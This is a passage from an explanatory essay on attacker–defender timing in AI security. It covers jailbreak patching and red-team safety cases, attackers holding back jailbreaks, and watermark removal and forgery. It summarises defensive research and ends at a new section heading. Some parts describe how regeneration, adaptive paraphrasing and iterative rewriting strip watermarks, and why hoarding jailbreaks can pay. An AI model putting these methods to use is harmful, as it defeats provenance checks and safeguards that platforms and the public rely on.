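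Attackers may also make up for a secret they don't know with other information. For image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that information about the model helped attackers most, but attackers without it could do almost as well if they knew about the training data or training process. Secrecy can also hinder honest testers, and so can randomness. Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness makes a defense harder to evaluate, so a low measured attack success rate may mean only that the tester's search failed.

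The case against seems stronger as a starting point, because a company can rarely observe q. A test should therefore report the attack success rate with the secret revealed, and report any improvement from secrecy separately. That improvement should count only if the test lets attackers try to discover the secret with as many queries and as much feedback as they would have in deployment. Unlike in the attack on Data Sentinel, their feedback must not depend on the secret in ways that an outsider's wouldn't.

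If the secret is a key, testers should also change it and replay the attacks that worked before. If those attacks still work, replacing a leaked key won't help. If they stop working, the company still has to show that it can replace the key faster than attackers can learn the new one. A company can rarely replace a secret design that quickly, because it would have to build another defense, so it should treat the design's protection as temporary.

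## What changes if the defender can respond to the attack?

A defender that can respond regains some of the advantage of moving last. How much depends on how fast it fixes a weakness and how many related attacks each fix stops. Most of the tests described so far ended once the attacker had succeeded or given up, but in deployment both sides can keep responding. A company that hosts its own model, unlike one that has released the weights, can notice a jailbreak and change the filter, and the attacker then has to get past the new version.

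### The faster side becomes the follower

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order of moves in a repeated game can depend on how often each side updates. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people try to game, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker deploys a rule first and everyone else responds immediately, whereas Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time.

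Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers can look for emails that get past it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead and the company moves last. An email that beats only the current filter is then of little use, because most of the week's clicks depend on filters that have already adapted to it. Spammers do better to choose emails that will still earn clicks after the filter has responded.

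The theorem divides time into periods, each with one update by the slower side and many by the faster side. With enough updates, the faster side gets close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side then acts as a Stackelberg leader, and play converges to the equilibrium in which it leads. The proof requires a large difference in speed and assumes that people learn well enough to do about as well over time as they would have with the best fixed choice.

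Zrnic and colleagues proved that the side that updates faster effectively moves last, but they proved it for strategic classification, not for jailbreaks. A person who rewrites a prompt every minute updates much faster than a company that patches daily, so the attacker still moves last within a single session. The company can be the faster side only over a longer period, when attackers occasionally invent new techniques and then reuse them for weeks.

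The earlier example with defenses D1 and D2 gives an idea of how fast the company must be. Suppose attackers choose between A1 and A2 once a week, and the company always switches to the better defense after some delay. An attacker who stays with A2 succeeds 20 percent of the time. One who alternates meets the wrong defense at the start of every week. If the delay takes up a share f of the week, this attacker's average success rate is

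½ × [80f + 20(1 − f)] + ½ × [60f + 10(1 − f)] = 15 + 55f percent.

| Company's delay | Attacker's better plan | Attack success rate | Margin at 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Stay with A2 | 20% | +10 |
| 1 day | Alternate | 22.9% | +7.1 |
| 3 days | Alternate | 38.6% | −8.6 |
| 7 days | Alternate | 70% | −40 |

The company passes if it responds within about 1.9 days. If it needs more than about 5.7 days, it would do better to leave D2 in place permanently and accept 60 percent, because the attacker is nearly ready to change again by the time the company switches.

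Whoever moves first can also exploit a predictable response. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who gained this way by signing off together, waiting for the pricing program to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then coming back. In some settings both sides prefer this order, and Zrnic and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a common kind of classifier, when people simply want the highest score. But that depends on the two sides having partly compatible goals, which a company and someone trying to jailbreak its model usually don't have.

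### How long do repairs take to cover every attack?

Majumdar and Chavan, whose model of deterrence appeared earlier, also work out how long a company has to keep finding and fixing attacks. They assume there are N possible attacks. In each round, testing has at least an ε chance of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The company fixes every attack it finds before the next round starts, and later updates never undo a fix.

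A given attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one attack survives can't exceed the sum of the N separate chances, so it is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

With 1,000 attacks (N) and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round (ε), it takes 991 rounds to be 95 percent sure that none is left, according to the paper's simplified formula, t ≥ ln(N/0.05)/ε. Solving the bound directly gives 986 rounds. At one round of patches a day, that is about 2.7 years.

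Most of the attacks disappear much sooner. The expected number remaining is at most 366 after 100 days and 26 after a year. But an attacker who moves last needs only one remaining attack. The time needed to eliminate them all depends much more on how hard the attacks are to find than on how many there are. A million attacks would take 1,682 rounds at the same discovery rate, while 1,000 attacks with a discovery chance of 0.1 percent would take 9,904 rounds, or 27 years.

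Repairs that cover whole families of attacks can shorten this a great deal. In another example from the paper, each round of testing picks one of N attacks at random. If each repair covers only the attack that testing found, the expected time to finish is N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds. For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7,485 rounds, or more than 20 years at one round a day. If the same attacks fall into 50 equal families and each repair covers a whole family, N is 50 and the expected time falls to 225 rounds. If only half of the repairs work, it is 450 rounds.

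The guarantee weakens when new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because a model can read longer conversations or use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack is still covered eventually, but there may always be some other attack that is not covered yet. Suppose ten new attacks become possible every day, and the company has a 1 percent chance per day of finding each one. The company eventually repairs every attack, after 100 days on average, but the backlog settles at about 1,000 attacks that an attacker could use.

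The assumption that repairs persist is also a strong one, because further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and accepting an update only if the updated model blocks every attack and none of the harmless requests. This guards against losing a known repair, but it doesn't show that a reworded version of an old attack will fail.

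### What repairs achieved in Tensor Trust

In the online game Tensor Trust, each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and submitted text to trick other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account and rewrite their instructions. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. It grouped near-copies of the same text into families and compared how often a family succeeded before and after its victim changed the defense.

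| Later attacks from the same family | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Against the account that changed its defense | 52% | 22% |
| Against other accounts in the same periods | 25% | 26% |

The steady rate against other accounts suggests that the attacks themselves hadn't stopped working. The two periods include partly different break-ins, but the result is similar for the 218 break-ins with later attacks in both periods, where the success rate fell from 54 to 24 percent. In the 203 of these cases that also had enough attacks on other accounts, the rate fell 24.5 percentage points more for the account that changed its defense than for the others (95 percent interval 13.3 to 36.2). When an account didn't change its defense after a break-in, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55 percent of the time.

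After a repair, an account was about as exposed to the family as everyone else's, so players seem to have fixed a particular weakness without becoming much safer than average. The repairs worked best against close copies. The relative fall was 47.4 points when counting only the exact text that had broken in, and 16.5 points with a looser definition of a family. In terms of the coverage bound, these players' repairs covered small families.

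The size of the effect is uncertain because this is observational data from a game. Players chose whether and when to change their defenses, and those who made changes may have been more careful in other ways. Attackers chose whom to attack again and may have returned mainly to accounts that looked weak. The 203 cases also involve unusually popular attacks and very active players, and the language models date from 2023.

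Defenders often don't respond even when they can. Owners changed their defense within a week after only 21 percent of break-ins. They came back within a week after 27 percent of break-ins, and when they did, they changed the defense within an hour in 32 percent of cases and within a week in 78 percent.

### From retrained filters to written policies

Companies can try to make each repair broader by generating their own variants of an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as an alternative to looking for a defense that stops every jailbreak in advance. A language model wrote about 1,000 variants for each of six jailbreak strategies, starting from one successful example of each, and the team retrained an input filter on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on modified strategies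 that the filter hadn't seen.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the protected models were GPT-4o and two small open models. The method also assumes that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward. The test used modified strategies to represent attackers who adapt, but nobody searched for new attacks on the retrained filter, so the defender moved last.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) lets both the attacker and the defender keep making moves. After an AI agent finishes a task, a judge model reads the whole record. If the agent did something harmful, another model turns the failure into a short written policy on what to check and how to respond. The system groups related policies under more general ones and adds the most relevant to the agent's instructions for later tasks. Because the agent doesn't need retraining, the defender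 can respond after every failure the judge identifies.

The team tested the defense against two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which refine their prompts based on the agent's replies. The attacker can therefore respond to the defense during each attempt to get a particular harmful result, while the defense learns only between attempts. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defense cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98 to 17.8 percent and X-Teaming's from 50 to 7.8 percent. Both rates would still exceed a tolerance of 5 percent, giving margins of about −13 and −3 points. The reductions were smaller on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which resisted more attacks even without the defense.

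Le and colleagues tested how much continued learning adds to a defense by running X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, with one version of the defense frozen after the first 100 targets. The attack succeeded on 23.4 percent of all targets without a defense, 13.4 percent with the frozen version and 9.4 percent with the version that kept learning. Policies that the frozen version already had therefore accounted for 10 points of the 14-point reduction, and continued learning accounted for the other 4. This was a single run, and the attack program did not change during it. Continued learning might help more against attackers who change their methods, or it might help less if the new methods are too unfamiliar for the stored policies to work. Le and colleagues list such novel attacks as a limitation.

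The judge's mistakes also become part of the defense. The judge counted some legitimate tasks as failures because they included a step that would be harmful on its own, and this led to policies that blocked similar tasks. On harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, the agent scored 66.9 percent without the defense, 64.7 percent with a frozen set of policies and 63.1 percent when the defense kept learning. An attacker might cause such mistakes deliberately, much as the drivers manipulated the pricing program, but neither attack program tried this.

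### Testing a 24-hour patch

This kind of response is hard to include in an ordinary red-team test, in which people paid by the developer look for ways around its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could include it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. In this one, the developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers caught, that people posted online, or that it bought through a bounty program. The red team works through a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how long the team spends getting around the safeguards.

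A red team can make patching look less useful than it is. Suppose the set contains 60 requests and a red teamer finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. The red teamer can get answers to all 60 in an afternoon, before any patch arrives. A real attacker working on a long project might have time to use only three answers a day. If the developer notices the jailbreak and patches it within 24 hours, that attacker gets three answers instead of 60.

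Clymer and colleagues have the developer patch every 24 hours or after the red teamer has obtained N answers, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers an attacker could use in a day, which is three in their example. This keeps the ratio of attacks to repairs roughly what it would be in deployment.

When jailbreaks are rare, the patching system may run only once or twice during the whole test, which provides little evidence of how well it works. The developer can then test it separately by taking a known jailbreak, making several edited versions and giving each to a different red teamer. This provides many more observations of what happens after a patch. But the edited versions all come from the same jailbreak, so the test is better at showing whether a patch works against similar jailbreaks than whether it helps against unrelated ones.

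Red teaming can also make patching look better than it is if the testers hand over every jailbreak they find. Real attackers don't do this, so the developer should have to discover the jailbreaks through the same classifiers, reports and bounties it would rely on in deployment. Clymer and colleagues forbid the developer to train on any red-team prompts it didn't discover this way, because the safeguards could otherwise become fitted to those particular testers.

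The safety case also allows a month for larger problems that a daily patch can't fix. To check whether a month is short enough, the developer simulates a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working. With the paper's example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because the simulated attackers need a long time to do serious harm, so the developer has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. This conclusion depends on the kind of harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about attacks that need only a few answers or a few days.

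### Harm that comes before the repair

A repair doesn't help people whom the attack has already harmed. If an attacker steals a customer's files in the first hour, patching the system a day later helps that customer no more than patching it a month later. Majumdar and Chavan note that incident reports help prevent a recurrence, but their guarantee doesn't cover the initial harm. Self-Evolving Defense has the same weakness because it starts each benchmark with no policies, and many of the successful attacks come early. A company can reduce this problem by loading policies from earlier attacks before release.

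When harm builds up gradually, an attack success rate understates the value of fast repair. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a company that can pay for both testing and faster repair faces the same 58 percent chance of compromise as one that can pay only for testing, but its average compromise time is 0.25 units instead of 0.58. A test that counts only successful attacks would rate the two companies equally, although the company with faster repair suffers less than half as much harm.

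### Patches that help the attacker

A patch can also reveal where the flaw was. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, an attacker can often work out what changed and write an exploit for users who haven't updated yet. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time this takes has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The defender still has to build the patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it.

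In their model, the share of protected users grows steadily after a patch ships, and an attacker with a working exploit can use it in every round. Suppose 10 percent of users install the patch each day. If the attacker needs seven days to turn the patch into an exploit, 30 percent of users are still exposed that day, 20 percent the next and 10 percent the day after, for an average of 0.6 days of exposure per user. If the attacker needs only one day, the average is 4.5 days, or 7.5 times as much.

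People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret until a patch is ready, commonly for up to 90 days. Landolt and colleagues argue that this works less well when attackers can find the same flaw with the same AI model. They recommend giving defenders a new model before its public release, and note that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities. In their model of attack and defense, giving both sides a better AI model at the same time doesn't help the defender, but giving it to the defender first does. The size of this benefit is uncertain because a panel of language models supplied the estimates of what each side can do.

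A company that hosts a chatbot is better able to respond to an attack than a software vendor, because it can update every user at once and attackers can't usually compare the old code with the new. Attackers can still send old and new prompts to see what has changed, but this takes longer and is easier to notice. Defenses that customers install themselves, such as downloadable filters, are much closer to ordinary software.

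In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and patching software with flaws that had no public fixes. In 117 rounds, the defender patched the code first and the attacker then saw the patch. The attacker won 115 of those rounds.

The defender also lost if its patch broke the program, so the 98 percent figure isn't the share of working patches that attackers bypassed. The team examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and a later attack succeeded. The attacker saw the patch in every round, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it helped.

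The team also checked whether other exploits still worked after a repair blocked the original one. Of the 524 intervals between code changes in which the original exploit no longer worked, 92 (18 percent) had at least one other exploit that did. Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, and many came from the same sessions, so the figure is not an estimate of how often finished patches fail. But it does show that a repair can pass a test that only replays the original attack while another exploit still works.

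Telling defenders about attacks can also spread the attacks. In Tensor Trust, players who had been broken into used the same text against somebody else within a week in 10.0 percent of cases, compared with 0.03 percent for comparable texts that were circulating at the time but that the player had never received. Nearly all of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique to the victim without the full text, or releasing the text only after the victim has changed the defense. Either could slow repairs, and nobody has yet tested the trade-off.

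### Attackers who wait

A company can only respond to attacks that it sees, and some attackers may have reason to hold their best ones back. Using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover and patch, while the models it might work on are becoming more useful. A blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, puts this into a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let τ be the time in which AI capabilities double, and suppose each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

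2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if this is negative. The post takes τ as roughly 4.3 months. If a jailbreak's half-life is a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the jailbreak's expected value. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker should use it immediately.

The model is not evidence that attackers do this. The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as some groups stockpile software exploits. The analogy is imperfect because a jailbreak that works on today's AI model may fail on the next one for reasons unrelated to patching. Attackers also have less reason to wait if they need money soon or fear that a rival will use the same jailbreak first.

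If some attackers do wait, fast patching has mixed effects. It makes a jailbreak less valuable once somebody uses it, which may lead its owner to save it for a more important target. An unused jailbreak never appears in incident reports, so its discovery chance ε in the coverage bound depends entirely on the company finding it in its own tests or other people finding it independently. If they never do, ε is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however quickly the company patches the attacks it does see. A month without reported attacks after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, unless testers were trying hard to break it then.

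## Who moves last when content is watermarked, altered and checked?

Whoever alters watermarked content acts after the service that marked it. The service can still act later by changing how its detector checks the content, but the detector can only find a signal that the service embedded at the start and that survived the alteration. The moves come in this order:

1. A service chooses a watermarking scheme and a secret key.
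2. It marks a text or image and publishes it.
3. Somebody alters a marked copy to remove the mark, or forges the mark on content that the service never produced.
4. A detector checks the copy it receives.

The service can update the detector at any time, for instance to also look for the mark in rotated images, and it can use a better scheme for new content. But it can't change the marks on copies that other people already have. If someone finds out next year how to remove this year's mark, they can remove it from everything the service published this year. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) notes that Google deployed a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini and that Anthropic later adopted a version for Claude, so this already matters for text in circulation.

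Removal makes the detector miss content that the service produced. Forgery makes it flag content that the service didn't produce, which could let someone blame a company for a fake picture or dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated. A detector may also flag unmarked content by chance, which is called a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked items that it flags. After a removal attack, the attack success rate is 100 percent minus the detection rate.

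A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything detects every mark. Many image watermarks hide a string of bits, and the detector counts how many match the service's string. In an unmarked image, about half match by chance. With 30 bits, the detector must require at least 26 matches to keep the false-positive rate below 0.01 percent, so it misses a marked image if five bits are wrong. With 256 bits, only about 62 percent have to match for the same false-positive limit. Even at 0.01 percent, a platform that checks ten million unmarked images would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

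### Photos that their owners can't protect again

Tools that protect photos against facial recognition are the clearest case of a first move that nobody can revise. Fawkes and LowKey make small changes to a person's photos before they post them. A facial recognition model that trains on these photos should learn misleading features and fail to recognize the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. Here, the person posting the photos is the defender and the company training the model is the attacker. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reverses these labels, as is usual in research on tampering with training data.

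"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that earlier work used the wrong game to test tools that alter photos to prevent facial recognition. In that static game, the user posts one set of altered photos, the company trains one model, and the game ends. The paper's dynamic game has many rounds, and the company keeps every photo it has collected. Once the company finds a training method that defeats the protection on the old photos, it can train on those alone and ignore newer ones with better protection. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. The protection therefore has to work against every model that anyone trains for years afterward.

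The team tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one celebrity protected all the photos they had "posted," and the team measured how often a model failed to recognize that person in unaltered photos. It gave the company two strategies:

- **Adapting.** The company runs the public protection tool on other people's photos and trains a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. This model identified all users with high accuracy despite the protection. A company could also pick out the altered photos with near-perfect accuracy.
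- **Waiting.** The company does nothing until better models appear. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against MagFace, a method published in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and was ineffective against a model fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP, which appeared the same month.

A company that waits benefits from moving last without choosing a best response, or even knowing that the protection exists, because computer vision improves in the meantime. The developers of Fawkes released a major update in April 2021, but an update can't protect photos that a company has already collected. Giving each user secret random changes might stop the company from adapting, but designing such a tool is an open problem, and the company could still wait for computer vision to improve.

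The order reverses if the person changes their appearance in front of the camera instead. The company has already committed to a model, so the person can adapt to it. With altered photos, the person usually can't find out whether the protection worked, because the company's model is private.

Later research on tools for artists reached a similar conclusion. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods such as upscaling could defeat the changes artists make to their images to prevent style imitation.

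A watermarking service is in a better position than someone who posts photos, because it controls the detector and can improve it. But anyone who holds a marked image can wait for better image models, which may remove marks that no current model can remove.

### Compression doesn't choose its target

Most alterations are routine, such as a platform compressing an image or a person cropping it, rather than attacks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's durability as the probability that a detector can still recover it after a random alteration of the kind media typically go through, given that it could before.

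Somebody who wants to remove the mark doesn't draw at random. If s(T) is the probability that the mark survives alteration T, then

durability = average of s(T) over typical alterations,

survival under attack = lowest s(T) over alterations that leave the content usable.

A single detection rate that covers both ordinary compression and deliberate removal can hide complete failure against attackers. Suppose people share 1,000 marked images. Ordinary compression is applied to 990 of them, and the mark survives it 95 percent of the time. The owners of the other ten deliberately and successfully remove the mark. The overall detection rate is 94 percent, although the detector missed all ten images whose owners were trying to deceive somebody.

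*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, shows the difference. It tested 24 watermarks that hide a string of bits in a finished image. After moderate JPEG compression, an average of 20 percent of the bits were wrong in small images and 7 percent in large ones. After regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the image, the figures were 37 and 31 percent. (Guessing would get 50 percent wrong.) Compression does less damage to large images because the detector shrinks them before reading the mark, which averages out small errors. Regeneration replaces the content itself, so shrinking helps much less.

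In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) found an even larger difference at a false-positive rate of one in a million. They compared two recent neural-network watermarks, TrustMark and Videoseal, with Broken-Arrows, an older scheme with a secret key. Among basic operations such as compression and sharpening, only JPEG compression at quality 5, which visibly ruins an image, defeated the detectors. They did not test rotation or cropping, which Abud and colleagues found to be among the most damaging ordinary changes.

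Attackers who could use the detector needed far smaller changes. With full access, they could remove the two recent watermarks with changes about an eighth the size of the watermark. To remove Broken-Arrows every time, they needed changes about a quarter larger than the watermark, even though the test gave them the secret key. When attackers got only yes-or-no answers to 2,000 queries, they still needed changes more than five times as large for Broken-Arrows as for the other two. A service that publishes its detector so that anyone can check an image therefore also helps attackers search for a best response.

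Videoseal did hold up better than Broken-Arrows when attackers had no access to the detector and were willing to change the image more. The test used only 200 images, but it shows that a watermark can withstand routine processing and still be easy to remove on purpose.

### Forty attacks, but none made to order

Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks (40 if different settings of the same attack are counted separately). Their test is mostly static, even though the attacks came after the marking, because only a few attacks target a particular scheme, such as TrustMark or StegaStamp. They acknowledge that attacks fully tailored to each watermark could give different results.

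Most of the results use a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. Across 39 attacks, detectors found the 24 bit-string watermarks in an average of 59 percent of small images and 72.5 percent of large ones. If removal may succeed in at most 30 percent of images, detectors must find the watermark in at least 70 percent, so the safety margin is −11 points for small images and +2.5 points for large ones.

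As with the jailbreak filters, an attacker who knows the results would do much better than this average by picking regeneration. It brought detection close to zero for most watermarks that a service adds after generating an image. The margin against this attacker would be nearly −70 points. Watermarks built into the generation process did much better, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. A service that controls its image generator could use one of these, but it would still need to test the scheme against attacks designed to defeat it.

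The choice of false-positive rate can change the result just as much. Averaged over the attacks, the detector for HiDDeN, a 30-bit watermark, found 82 percent of marks when it was allowed to wrongly flag one in ten unmarked images, but only 1 percent when it was allowed to wrongly flag one in 100 million.

### Attackers who know the scheme but not the key

Some recent papers separate attackers by what they know. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark that hides a message in generated text, for instance to identify the user who requested it. The paper's non-adaptive attacker edits the text without regard to the watermark. Its adaptive attacker knows the whole scheme except the key and can practice on a copy of the scheme. Neither attacker can use the detector to check whether an edit worked.

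The table shows how much of an 18-bit message the decoder recovered from 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The team turned off PURA's error correction for this test.

| Attack | Kind of attacker | Bits correct | Whole message correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of 10% of tokens | Non-adaptive | 98.4% | 84.8% |
| General paraphrasing program | Non-adaptive | 90.8% | 37.8% |
| Smoothing Attack | Adaptive | 85.2% | 22.7% |
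| RLCracker | Adaptive | 84.2% | 21.8% |
| SIRA | Adaptive | 80.9% | 14.5% |
| Paraphraser trained to evade watermarks | Adaptive | 78.2% | 8.7% |

A company that had tested only random replacement would expect to identify the user about 85 percent of the time, but against the strongest adaptive attack it would succeed less than 10 percent of the time. Knowledge of the scheme may not explain the whole difference, because the adaptive attacks also disrupted more of the text. About 40 percent of the usable evidence survived the general paraphraser, compared with 29 to 37 percent for the adaptive attacks. Neither the paraphraser nor the adaptive attacks systematically pushed the decoder toward wrong bits. Holding the amount of rewriting fixed would give a fairer estimate of how much knowing the scheme helps an attacker.

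The team came closer to this with an artificial attacker that could use the secret key to choose its edits. When it replaced 10 percent of the tokens, the decoder got 93.2 percent of the bits right, compared with 98.4 percent after random replacement. When it could replace up to 40 percent, the decoder got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. The test shows how much the scheme relies on the key staying secret, though it isn't meant to be realistic.

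Longer texts help the defender because they carry many more copies of the evidence. At 5,000 tokens, the decoder recovered more than 98 percent of the bits after each of the four adaptive attacks. However, all four attacks are older than PURA, so an attack designed against it might do more damage.

The recovery rates also don't measure how often the decoder would point to the wrong person. The decoder returns one of 262,144 possible 18-bit messages for any text, marked or not. Suppose a company has assigned 1,000 of these messages to users and unmarked text decodes to random bits. About 0.4 percent of unmarked texts would then appear to identify a user. If the company had assigned every message, every unmarked text would appear to do so. To act on such evidence, a company needs a separate test of whether the text carries a mark, with its own false-positive rate.

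Yossef and colleagues say that they tested only non-adaptive changes and haven't established security against deliberate removal or forgery. Their watermark works with any generator, even one the service can't inspect. The service generates several candidate images and uses a secret key to choose one based on their content. Averaged over keys, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the watermark doesn't lower image quality.

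The drawback is a high false-positive rate for single images. With 32 candidates, the detector found 92 percent of unaltered marked images but also flagged 20 percent of unmarked ones. Given ten images from one source, it detected every marked set at the same false-positive rate. After rotations, crops and similar changes, it found only 48 percent of single marked images.

A better detector can't fully solve this problem. The service can return an image that the detector flags only if the detector would flag at least one of the candidates by chance. With N candidates, the probability of that is at most N times the false-positive rate, so

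detection rate ≤ N × false-positive rate.

With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate for a single image can't exceed 32 percent. At 0.01 percent, the rate used in WARP, it can't exceed 0.32 percent, so this kind of watermark works better for checking many posts from one account than for judging a single image.

### A mark that survives everything also helps forgers

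Forgers can put the mark on new content, or they can start with genuinely marked content and change what it shows. The main obstacle to the first approach is a secret key. Gesny and Giboulot point out that many modern detectors have no key, so copying or erasing a mark becomes trivial once the detector is public. Abud and colleagues found that applying the same keyless watermark a second time usually erases the first one. A mark with a key could survive if the second application used a different key.

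A key doesn't prevent the second kind of forgery. If a mark survives every edit, it will also survive an edit that turns an innocent picture into a defamatory one. A service therefore wants the mark to survive compression but disappear when an edit changes the picture's meaning. Yossef and colleagues tested this by having an image editor replace the main subject of a picture. At a nominal false-positive rate of 20 percent, their detector flagged 23 percent of the edited marked images and 17 percent of the edited unmarked ones, which means little of the mark remained. For Tree-Ring, a watermark built into the generation process, the figures were 50 and 32 percent.

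These differences are uncertain because each group has only 60 images. Nobody chose the edits to preserve the mark, and a forger who chose them for that purpose might succeed much more often. WARP, PURA and the semantic watermark's main tests all measure whether a genuine mark survives, so even their best results are weak evidence about forgery.

### Why enough rewriting defeats any watermark

The best-known impossibility result for marks on generated content is in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). It concerns strong watermarks, which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without substantially lowering the quality of the content. The paper proves that such watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

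- The attacker can judge whether a piece of content is a good response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality. By repeating them a feasible number of times, it can move from one good response to almost any other.

The attacker doesn't need the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which scheme the service used. It keeps changing the content and rejects any change that lowers the quality. After enough changes, the result is almost independent of the original. The original was the attacker's only connection to the key, so the result is almost independent of the key too.

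The false-positive rate then limits detection. Suppose the detector flags any given piece of content with probability at most ε when the key is chosen at random, and the rewriting leaves a remaining dependence of at most δ on the original. The chance that the detector flags the final version is at most

ε + δ.

If both are 1 percent, the detector finds the mark at most 2 percent of the time. Updating the detector afterward gives the service the last move but doesn't help, because any new detector with a low false-positive rate is subject to the same bound.

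The proof is convincing under its assumptions, but they may not always hold. Yossef and colleagues argue that someone who sees only an image can't tell which parts the prompt asked for and which the generator chose, so removing the generator's choices might change something essential. This objection is reasonable when the attacker finds an image online, but people who generate an image themselves know what they asked for. The second assumption can also fail when the attacker needs one particular picture rather than any equally good picture for the same prompt.

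The theorem also doesn't imply that removing a watermark is easy. Gesny and Giboulot found the original paper's image attack slow and inefficient, but a simplified version worked far better with a fraction of the computation. Their version measured how close the image stayed to the marked one, not how well it matched a prompt, so it doesn't test the theorem, but it is evidence about how much computation removal takes. A watermark can still be useful if removing it takes more effort than most people will make.

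### When the watermark is inside a classifier

Watermarks can also identify a model instead of its output. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies watermarks for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The owner plants a backdoor that makes the model answer certain secret queries wrongly, and can later use those queries to recognize a stolen copy. The results don't apply directly to marks on generated text or images.

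In the watermark protocol, the owner first commits to a classifier and a set of queries. A suspected thief receives both and answers last. Let ε be the error rate allowed for the classifier on ordinary inputs. The watermark works if a thief with limited computing power is bound to answer more than a share 2ε of the queries wrongly, while someone with enough computing power to train their own model can keep their errors within that share. The thief must also be unable to tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

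The protocol for defending a classifier against misleading inputs has a different order, in which the defender moves last. The defender trains a classifier, the attacker studies it and chooses inputs, and the defender then decides whether to flag them. The defense works if it accepts ordinary inputs and, for any inputs from a computationally limited attacker, either flags them or misclassifies at most a fraction 7ε of them.

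The main theorem is that every learning task allows at least one of a watermark of this kind, a defense of this kind, and a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with given resources could build. As with attack A3 in the earlier example, the attacker doesn't need to move last.

These possibilities can overlap. Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that allow both a watermark and a defense. They also prove that a defense exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, when the task has bounded VC dimension, meaning that the patterns it involves are limited in complexity. Their example of a transferable attack uses fully homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data. The example proves that such attacks can exist, but not that they exist for everyday tasks such as recognizing faces.

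The theorem also leads to a rule of thumb. If an attacker can run T steps of computation, about T² steps are enough for a defender to build a defense whenever one exists under the paper's assumptions. If a defender with that much computation fails, this is evidence that the task allows a transferable attack, which would rule out a watermark in this framework.

Needing the square of the attacker's number of steps quickly becomes impractical for the defender. If the attacker takes a million steps, the defender needs about a trillion. If the attacker takes 10²⁰ steps, roughly a day's work for one fast AI chip, the defender would need about 10⁴⁰, far more than all the world's computers could perform in a lifetime.

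## Who moves last after a model has been made to forget, or its weights released?

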